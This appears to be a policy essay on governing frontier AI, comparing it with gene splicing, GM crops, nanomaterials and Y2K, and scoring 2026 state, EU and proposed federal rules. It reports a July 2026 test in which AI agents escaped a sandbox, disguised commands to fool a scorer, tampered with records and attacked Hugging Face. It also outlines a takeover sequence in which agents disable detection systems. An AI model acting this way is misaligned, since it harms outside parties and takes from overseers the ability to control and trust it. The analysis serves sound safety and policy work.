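OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, judged it more than halfway from the simple cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the sequence she fears, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems meant to find it. They draw in newer and more capable models while the company hands over more of its work. Governments and armies eventually depend on the compromised systems, which can then seize power. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

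In the July attack, agents escaped, cooperated on a large scale and tampered with records, which is good evidence that the early part of this sequence is possible. The evidence for the later part is much weaker. The agents were after a test score, and Cotra acknowledges that they were not trying very hard to hide from people. One reader of her essay suggested that "rogue" might be the wrong word for a system that is trying very hard to finish its task. Such a system can still do great damage if it treats another company's security as an obstacle. But a takeover would require many agents to pursue an aim for months or years against people trying to stop them, and nobody has observed that.

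The test conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about any single run, but companies run released models far more often than they run such tests. A hundred times as many runs at a hundredth of the rate would produce the same expected number of break-ins.

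How much the incident should change an estimate of catastrophic risk depends on how much likelier it was in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safer one. Suppose somebody put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent beforehand and thinks such an attack three times as likely in the dangerous world. The new estimate is

(0.05 × 3) / (0.05 × 3 + 0.95) = 0.136, or about 14 per cent.

Someone who thinks badly designed tests would have led to the attack in either world should stay at 5 per cent. Both can accept every fact in the two reports.

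### Frontier AI beside the earlier technologies

| | Gene splicing | GM crops | Nanomaterials | Y2K | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Clear steps, several unmeasured | Clear for weeds, vague for food | Clear for long fibres | Fully understood | Observed for cheating and break-ins, disputed for takeover |
| Safe tests | Yes, on mice | Mostly, in feeding and field trials | Partly, since cancers take decades | Yes, by changing the clock | Partly, but a test can itself cause harm |
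| Containment | Sealed rooms and weakened bacteria | Failed several times | Ventilation and masks | Fail-safe design and manual control | Failed in July 2026 |
| Reversibility | An escape might have been permanent | Escaped genes are permanent | Lung damage is permanent | Mostly repairable | A company can switch off its own model but not recall published copies |
| Number of actors | Few laboratories at first | A few big seed companies, many farmers | Hundreds of companies | Nearly every organisation | Few leading developers, many users |
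| Commercial rivalry | Weak in 1974, growing by 1978 | Strong | Moderate | Little effect on repairs | Very strong |
| Time to learn | Years | Decades | Decades | Until a fixed date | Months between large advances |

The fear of a takeover has a better basis than the fear of grey goo had. Nobody had built the machine that grey goo required, whereas frontier models exist and have already escaped from a test. The fear of a takeover is closer to the NIH's 1976 calculation, in which biologists could name every step but had no figures for several. Researchers can measure some steps in Cotra's sequence, such as how often agents escape or evade a monitor, but the last steps depend on how companies and armies will behave, which no laboratory test can measure.

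Safe testing is harder than it was for gene splicing. AI researchers can experiment on weaker models, much as the NIH used a mouse virus, but a stronger model may do things the weaker one could not. The July tests were meant to help OpenAI decide what safeguards its models needed, but they harmed another company.

Containing AI agents is also a different problem from containing bacteria. A bacterium gets through a barrier by chance, so biologists could sensibly set a maximum rate of escape. An AI agent can search for a gap and tell others where it is. Suppose 1,000 agents each independently have a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, the expected number of escapes is one. The chance that at least one agent finds a way out is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If that agent can tell the rest, all 1,000 can escape, and the expected number rises to about 632.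 An estimate that assumes agents can't share what they find would therefore be far too low if they can.

A company can shut down a model on its own computers, and OpenAI locked away the research model after the attack. But once somebody publishes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall the copies, just as nobody can remove the GM grass from Oregon. OpenAI expects other models, including freely available ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so a precaution that covers only the leading developers may delay a danger without removing it.

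In one respect AI should be easier to control than Y2K or nanomaterials, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. But rivalry between those companies makes control harder. Unlike a bank that repaired its computers before 2000, an AI company that slows down bears most of the losses itself, while everyone shares the added safety. Its incentives are more like those of the nanotube makers who preferred not to test their products.

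Rivalry also restricts what outsiders can learn. Molecular biologists competed for discoveries but published their results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers advance faster. That may be a good reason, since publication could intensify the race, but other scientists can't check a conclusion if they can't see most of the evidence for it.

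### Learning at the speed of the technology

Biologists had time to study K-12 because the bacterium changed little between 1974 and 1978, whereas AI models change while people are studying them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) measure progress by *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. On tasks that mostly involve software, the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

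At that rate the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6)). It would nearly quadruple during a pause as long as the one on gene splicing, if development continued elsewhere. Over a period as long as that between the biologists' letter of July 1974 and the first NIH rules in June 1976, it would grow about eightyfold. A rule based on tests of one year's models may therefore be out of date before it takes effect. Quarterly revisions like those the NIH made after 1978 would roughly keep up, but a process as slow as Europe's, which took seven years to make and implement a decision on gene-edited plants, would not.

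The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by more than a factor of two in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

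Tasks in a test are also tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time, as projected from METR's measure, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The projected lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. This is a strong objection to forecasting the automation of whole jobs from test results. It is less reassuring about computer break-ins, because an attacking agent can usually tell at once whether it has succeeded, as it can in METR's tests.

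AI may also be shortening the time available to learn about it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. That date depends on a model that uses an uncertain estimate, and most of the evidence for the estimate is secret. But if regulators wait for a precise estimate, the acceleration may happen before they act.

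### Experts who disagree about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, personally puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he considers current models low-risk. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *"Sock puppets"* (2026). He reasons that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. The July attack fits that explanation closely. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, is worried enough to urge safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies.

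These researchers know the technology well, but a takeover also depends on how armies, banks and power companies operate. They could be overestimating the danger because they lack expertise outside their field, as the recombinant DNA researchers did, or they could be seeing a real danger that outsiders miss, as toxicologists did when they compared long nanotubes with asbestos.

The political scientist John Mueller relies on the record of past predictions. Besides the interwar fear of chemical weapons, he cites the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. Such failures are a reason to distrust confident forecasts, but they can't show that the next one is very unlikely to come true. A simple rule estimates the chance of something that has not happened in *n* comparable trials as 1 / (*n* + 2). This gives about 8 per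 cent after ten false predictions, and 1 per cent only after 98. The rule is crude, and the cases are hardly comparable. The record of extinction predictions can also contain only false ones, because nobody would survive to record one that came true.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of exaggerated AI claims, accepts that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had said on television that humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus thought some of Coxon's claims were true and others speculative, but regarded extinction by 2030 as a fantasy that had made the real problems worse. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026) also accepts that AI systems pose risks but denies that they are going rogue. One can agree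 with both about extinction and still think the July attack is a good reason for stronger containment.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will adapt much more slowly than the models improve. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour many defences over relying mainly on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They call societal resilience the most neglected of these defences. They doubt that AI research is close to being fully automated, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced in their first trials.

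This is close to Wildavsky's argument for resilience, and it has the same strengths and limits. Backups and rehearsed repairs would help against a break-in by either a criminal or an escaped agent, and they would be worth having even if the fear of takeover proved unfounded. They would help much less against a loss that nobody could recover from. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to protecting existing institutions for their own sake.

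The break-even test narrows this disagreement a little. If the chance of extinction is near 10 per cent, even an expensive measure is worth taking if it removes a reasonable part of the risk. But the size of the danger does not show which measures would do so. Somebody can accept Hubinger's estimate and still reject a pause in which nobody learns anything, or accept Marcus's and still support cheap tests and better sandboxes.

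### Asilomar and Y2K as models for AI

AI researchers deliberately borrowed the Asilomar precedent. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI at the same Californian centre. It produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants who voted on it. One was that developers should cooperate so that competition did not lead them to neglect safety. But the principles had no equivalent of the NIH's containment levels, and no funding agency could withdraw money from a company that ignored them.

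In March 2023 the institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Bengio. The letter proposed using the time to develop shared safety procedures that outside experts would audit. No leading company is known to have paused in response.

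The 1974 pause was much easier to comply with than the one proposed in the 2023 letter, because it left most biologists free to carry on with other work. The 2023 letter used a model's general power as a proxy for danger, and its pause would have halted the main business of several rival companies. OpenAI's pause after the July attack was more like the biologists' because it responded to a specific problem and gave engineers time to fix it, although it applied to only one company.

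Critics such as Blue and Hogan have questioned the use of Asilomar as a model for AI. The 1975 meeting's narrow agenda supports some doubts. A meeting of AI developers with a similarly narrow agenda could agree on how to build better sandboxes without asking whether the public wants the systems inside them. The comparison also makes self-regulation look easier than it is, because the main funder of the biologists' research soon backed their agreement.

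Y2K was better understood and easier to fix than the risks of frontier AI. Engineers knew exactly what the bug was, had a fixed deadline, and could repair a program without the program circumventing the repair. People who call the fear of AI the new Y2K usually mean that experts and consultants are again frightening everyone about a disaster that won't happen. The comparison does fit some of the spending, since a company can waste money on AI safety consultants just as it could on checking microwave ovens for date faults.

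Sceptics about Y2K could also point to countries that did little and suffered little. No such comparison is possible for extinction, because a country that took no precautions could endanger all the others. For smaller harms, regulators could compare, for instance, how often agents escape at companies that monitor every test and at companies that don't. Waiting for failures to appear also requires reliable records. Britain's faulty Down's syndrome tests went unnoticed because the computer produced plausible results, and an agent can deliberately create the same difficulty by disguising its commands.

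### How much evidence should come before rules

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired and about 30 countries backed, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI can advance so quickly that governments have to decide before there is much evidence about a risk. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave governments unprepared when the harm arrives. Regulators in any field face both risks, but AI may also change before a study of it is finished.

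*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that a scientific understanding of AI's risks should guide policy. It recommends studying *marginal* risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, restricting it achieves little. The paper also recommends that companies disclose more and that governments agree in advance which findings would trigger which policies. The European Commission's version of precaution lacked such triggers.

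Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The researchers also point out that AI companies control much of the relevant information. They therefore think regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals that would help governments find and study risks.

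Both positions favour more disclosure and research, and they differ mainly over what governments should do while the evidence is missing. The history of nanomaterials supports Casper and colleagues on this point, because officials who asked companies to volunteer data received very little. Bommasani and colleagues have the stronger case on burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on publishing model weights, because Europe's treatment of GM crops shows that a restriction can long outlast the reasons for it.

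The July attack showed that agents can escape from a test and attack an outside company, so rules on containment and on reporting such incidents already have the kind of evidence that Bommasani and colleagues ask for. It remains deeply uncertain whether agents could take over a company or a country, and outside researchers can't reduce that uncertainty by themselves because some of the relevant records are confidential.

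Some lawyers argue that governments are not free to wait, because international law already requires precaution. They cite the Rio Declaration and states' duty to prevent activities under their control from seriously harming other states. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. But the Rio Declaration is not binding and concerns the environment, and the WTO panel on GM crops declined to settle the legal status of the precautionary principle. The argument gives stronger support to the claim that a government can't ignore AI risks than to any particular rule. Even the Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, so a court would still have to compare the cost of a rule with the harm it might prevent.

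## Frontier AI rules judged by the record

Governments have begun regulating frontier AI while researchers still disagree about how much evidence should come before regulation. By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws on it, and six companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House. Members of Congress had also proposed three bills that would let officials block dangerous models.

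### Four laws, an accord and three bills

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Partly in response to the controversy over that bill, state legislators then emphasized transparency more and liability less (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same elements in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Illinois was the first state to require yearly outside audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

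The European Union's AI Act covers more companies. Since August 2025, anyone supplying a new general-purpose model in Europe has had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the largest models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, and models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

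| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers using over 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
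| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible | All makers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation for all; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Safety team and outside auditor by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
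| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Frontier developers, by size | Risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Government tests before internal or public use, possible limits on growth in capabilities |

The companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities, keep them from hacking other systems, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review progress. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce these promises. The companies agreed the dates with the administration in December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that none is a deadline for the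 auditors to finish.

Federal agencies also review some models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give officials early access to their models (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). A presidential order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme and ruled out compulsory licensing (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). The government has kept the details of the scheme confidential. Advocacy groups have asked the president to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

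All three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent reviewers and set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

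### Scoring the rules

The next table shows how the rules score against the six criteria drawn from the earlier episodes. The scores are judgements about the rules' design, because most of the rules are too new to have results and the bills may change.

| | State laws | EU duties | Accord | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated path to harm | Good: names mass casualties and loss of control | Partial: "systemic risk" is broad | Partial: names hacking | Good: catastrophic risk | Unclear: depends on the tests chosen | Good: includes automated AI research |
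| Guards against lasting loss | Weak: mainly reports | Partial: officials can restrict a model | Weak: no enforcement | Good: officials can block a model | Partial: acts at release | Good: covers internal use |
| Cost in proportion | Good: mostly documents | Fair: smaller firms also covered | Good: very cheap | Fair: audits | Uncertain: every release waits | Uncertain: could slow development |
| Produces evidence | Good: incident reports, some audits | Partial: much stays confidential | Partial: audits without an end date | Good: audits and reports | Partial: outside tests | Good: evaluators on site |
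| Revision | Partial: yearly advice in California | Good: Commission can change the threshold | None | Partial: reviewers can update tests | Partial: regulator can update tests | Good, but starts late |
| Aimed at the critical few | Good | Partial: two levels | Good: six companies | Good: by size | Good | Good |

SB 53 does well on evidence because the law was designed to produce it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a division of labour in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, and public bodies check the claims. But the duty to report incidents is narrow. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally require reports only when there is actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, though they also cover cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring.

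Lawyers could argue over whether a company would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July, because it injured nobody and the agents that disguised their commands did so mainly to fool an automatic scorer. The most serious publicly known incident shouldn't be a borderline case under laws meant to collect reports of such incidents. California's 15-day reporting deadline is also long, since the July agents sent their 70,000 messages in less than a week. The deadline falls to 24 hours only if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

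No AI rule yet has a revision procedure as active as the one the NIH used for gene splicing. From 2027, California officials must advise every year on whether to update the definitions in the state's law, but only the legislature can change them. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes", yet most of the act would take effect 18 months after passage. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would increase 32-fold in that time. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, which is sensible because it protects against the losses that are hardest to repair.

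The rules focus on the right companies but don't always apply at the right time. The July attack came mostly from an unreleased research model. A licence needed only for release would not have covered the model, but the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would have.

The state laws probably cost little. Three outside investigators learned a great deal about the July attack in six days at OpenAI, which suggests that investigations are limited more by access to records than by money. Licensing could have much greater drawbacks. The length of tasks that models can handle currently doubles every 3.6 months, so if approval took three months, the newest model on sale would handle tasks only about 56 per cent as long as those handled by the newest model inside a company (2 to the power −3/3.6). The public would lose some of the benefits, and companies would have a stronger reason to use their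 best models internally, where a release licence does not apply.

### Staged release from GPT-2 to Claude Fable 5

Developers can also take precautions that no law requires. In a staged release, a company first gives a model to a few users, or publishes a weaker version, and widens access as it learns more.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It first released a small version with 124 million parameters, then larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the models' texts, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so releasing the full model added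 little danger.

Releasing GPT-2 in stages imposed little burden and produced some useful measurements. It gave limited protection because two graduate students had built and published a similar model by August. Although the process looked gradual, each stage was permanent because OpenAI could not take back the model's parameters once it had published them.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for a more practical reason. The model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them find and repair weaknesses in their software. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a remarkable shift in American debate about AI policy began with this announcement. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the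 ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear evidence that the model was better at finding them.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. According to Mills, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, because researchers had found ways round the safeguards.

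A head start for defenders can be valuable even if nobody learns anything new about the danger. In an invented example, immediate release would carry a 10 per cent chance of $5 billion in damage, and two months of repairs would prevent 40 per cent of it. The delay is then worth

0.1 × 0.4 × $5 billion = $200 million,

and a company should restrict the model if the public loses less than that by using older models for two months. The benefit disappears if software owners don't install the repairs, or if a rival releases an equally capable model in the third week.

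The two releases therefore meet most of the criteria, because the path to harm was clear, the delay was short, and the restriction applied to a single model. But they lacked an outside check on when to move to the next stage. A company under commercial pressure decides for itself that its safeguards are good enough, and in June outsiders found the weaknesses after the public had the model. A published condition, such as a period in which independent testers fail to get past the safeguards, would make staged release more like the NIH's gradual relaxation of its laboratory rules.

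### Containment levels for dangerous experiments

The NIH regulated experiments, whereas most AI rules focus on plans and products. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that these rules leave a gap, because the summer's cyberattacks happened before any customer had access to the models. It cites a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong, and calls for policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based protocols for AI research.

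The NIH's two scales, one for the laboratory and one for the bacterium, are a workable pattern for AI rules. The first would cover the computers, including whether they have any route to the internet and whether agents can exchange messages. The second would cover the model, since a company can test a weaker version or leave the normal safeguards on. A released model doing office tasks might need only good records. An unreleased model practising break-ins with reduced safeguards, as in July, would need computers physically cut off from outside networks, constant monitoring, and a rule that the test stops at the first forbidden message. OpenAI staff had noticed such messages in late May, so that rule might have prevented the attack.

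MacCarthy and Beier warn that a sufficiently capable model might escape from the best sandbox anyone can build today. The scale would therefore need a top category of experiments that are banned for now, like the six kinds the NIH forbade in 1976. It would also need a legal basis, because the NIH could withhold grants, but AI companies pay for their own research. Congress failed to pass a law covering private gene-splicing companies in 1977, and the same gap would matter far more for AI.

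### Reports, and protection for people who share them

Compulsory reporting is the easiest lesson to transfer. France's compulsory nanomaterial register drew far more reports than Britain's voluntary scheme, and an AI company has even more to lose by publicising its failures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a system for reporting harmful events because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent all of them. Reports would also allow comparisons that most arguments about AI lack, such as how often agents escape at companies with different kinds of monitoring.

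A law like the 1998 US one that protected shared Y2K information could encourage AI companies to disclose more than the legal minimum. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Duball quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawyers at both companies therefore have good reason to tell engineers to say little. A similar law could limit the use of safety reports as evidence against the companies that share them, while still letting people sue over the damage and prove it with other evidence.

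Companies would need to send details of how agents got out of a sandbox to a confidential clearing house first, because a public description could help an attacker or end up in the next model's training data. The 1998 law's antitrust exemption for repairs would also need adapting. It could sensibly cover sharing a better sandbox, but an agreement between rivals to delay their products looks much more like the collusion that antitrust law is meant to prevent. If governments want companies to slow down together, they will probably have to authorise or organise it themselves.

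### Fix on failure and the limits of liability

Fix on failure remains a reasonable policy for many AI errors, such as a chatbot giving customers the wrong opening hours. It works poorly when the harm is hidden or permanent, as when an agent conceals its tampering or a stolen model spreads.

Legal liability is a form of fix-on-failure that also gives companies a reason to prevent the failure. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR the risks will fall only with robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed set of rules. It says liability would attach consequences to breaches of the other obligations, but finds that the proposal had not yet turned the principle into a workable standard.

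Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company worth $200 billion that causes $2 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so even if courts worked perfectly, it would have to take only a tenth of such a loss into account. Liability can work well for smaller harms, like the cost of cleaning up after a break-in, but for the largest ones it has to supplement rules that apply beforehand.

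### Pausing among rivals

AI companies cannot pause as easily as biologists did in 1974, because each company risks a lasting commercial loss if it alone slows down. MacCarthy and Beier call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by going ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped.

The 2026 proposals try to solve this through governments or joint standards. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for pacing, which MacCarthy and Beier describe as holding development back until adequate control technology exists. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human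 ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

These proposals resemble the 1974 letter more than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, because they tie the end of the delay to safety conditions rather than a date. This makes people more likely to learn something during the delay, but it also makes it harder to limit how long the delay lasts. If nobody can say what adequate safeguards are, companies could treat the condition as already met, while opponents of AI could say it never will be, as the Philippine court in effect did with Golden Rice.

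*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US could start slowing AI progress alone, and that this would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less to steal. This is plausible where Chinese progress depends on American models, but Chinese companies also do their own research, which would narrow the American lead. A short American delay with a specific purpose, such as repairing sandboxes, is therefore easier to justify than a long one. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that addresses pacing directly. Hashim and colleagues interpret it as giving officials enough power, in effect, to ban fully automated AI research.

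### Tests that cannot settle the question

Unlike the mouse experiments on K-12, an AI test soon goes out of date, because it applies to one model with particular tools and safeguards. Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model fails in 0.3 per cent of runs, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 1,000 test runs will show no failures (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), yet a company running the model a million times a day would see about 3,000 failures daily. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of agents that study how a scorer works.

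AI rules should still produce evidence, but they should not depend on a single decisive experiment. Regulators need a continuing record from real use, the power to act on it, and the staff to do this work. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a compulsory test is binding only to the extent that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can keep up with every release. It adds that because there are roughly five frontier companies, officials could do the testing themselves, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

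### Computing power, capability and perplexity

Every rule has to say which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computing that goes into training, because companies know it before they finish a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives

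6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Such a model exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵ but not California's 10²⁶. Both thresholds use computing as a proxy for danger, much as Europe's crop laws used gene splicing, and the proxy will become outdated in the same way. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year could be matched next year by one that needed about 7 × 10²⁵, which would fall outside California's law. The California report therefore advises lawmakers to allow for changes to the metric as well as the threshold.

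Tests of dangerous abilities measure something closer to the harm. But they can come too late, because a company must build a model before testing it, and a test of hacking ability can itself lead to a break-in. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

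Officials deciding whether to block a model need to know the probability of the harm as well as its size. If blocking the model costs $300 million in lost benefits and would prevent the harm entirely, it is worthwhile for a $1 billion harm only if the probability is above 30 per cent. For a $100 billion harm, the threshold is 0.3 per cent. Officials who required the same degree of proof for both would demand too much for the larger harm or too little for the smaller.

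Altman and Brockman suggested a different yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, works on any text and changes smoothly as models improve, so companies could check it during training without letting a model attack anything.

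Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The last objection is the most serious, because a company at its limit could stop improving the model's predictions and train it to write and run attack code instead, and the measure would stay the same while the danger grew. To game the measure, a developer could simply spread the model's probabilities more evenly without changing which word it ranks first.

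Computing power or perplexity is therefore best used to decide which models need a closer look, just as the European size definition is better for deciding who reports nanomaterials than for banning them. Capability tests and incident records should determine what happens next.

### Too heavy or too weak

Opponents of these rules expect them to entrench large companies, as approval costs did for GM crops. The danger is real, since an audit costing $5 million a year would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold but 0.01 per cent of one with $50 billion. It is smaller so far than it was for GM crops, because companies below the threshold are exempt from most state duties. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, also tied duties to a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced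 AI* (2026). Licensing would be harder on newcomers, because a start-up with one product can't sell anything while it waits for a licence.

Industry groups also worry that audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets and private records. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice raises this objection to an earlier federal draft in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Confidential audits can meet much of this objection. OpenAI supports compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). But a large company can favour a rule because it is sensible, because smaller rivals would find it harder to comply with, or both.

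A broader criticism is that precautionary rules suit general-purpose models badly. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommends regulating particular applications instead. This makes sense for AI that advises doctors or screens job applicants, where existing regulators know what can go wrong. It would not have helped in July, when the harm came from a test and there was no application to regulate. But delaying medical or scientific uses of AI would do harm that is easy to miss, as delaying Golden Rice did, and this is a good reason to keep reporting duties separate from permission to release.

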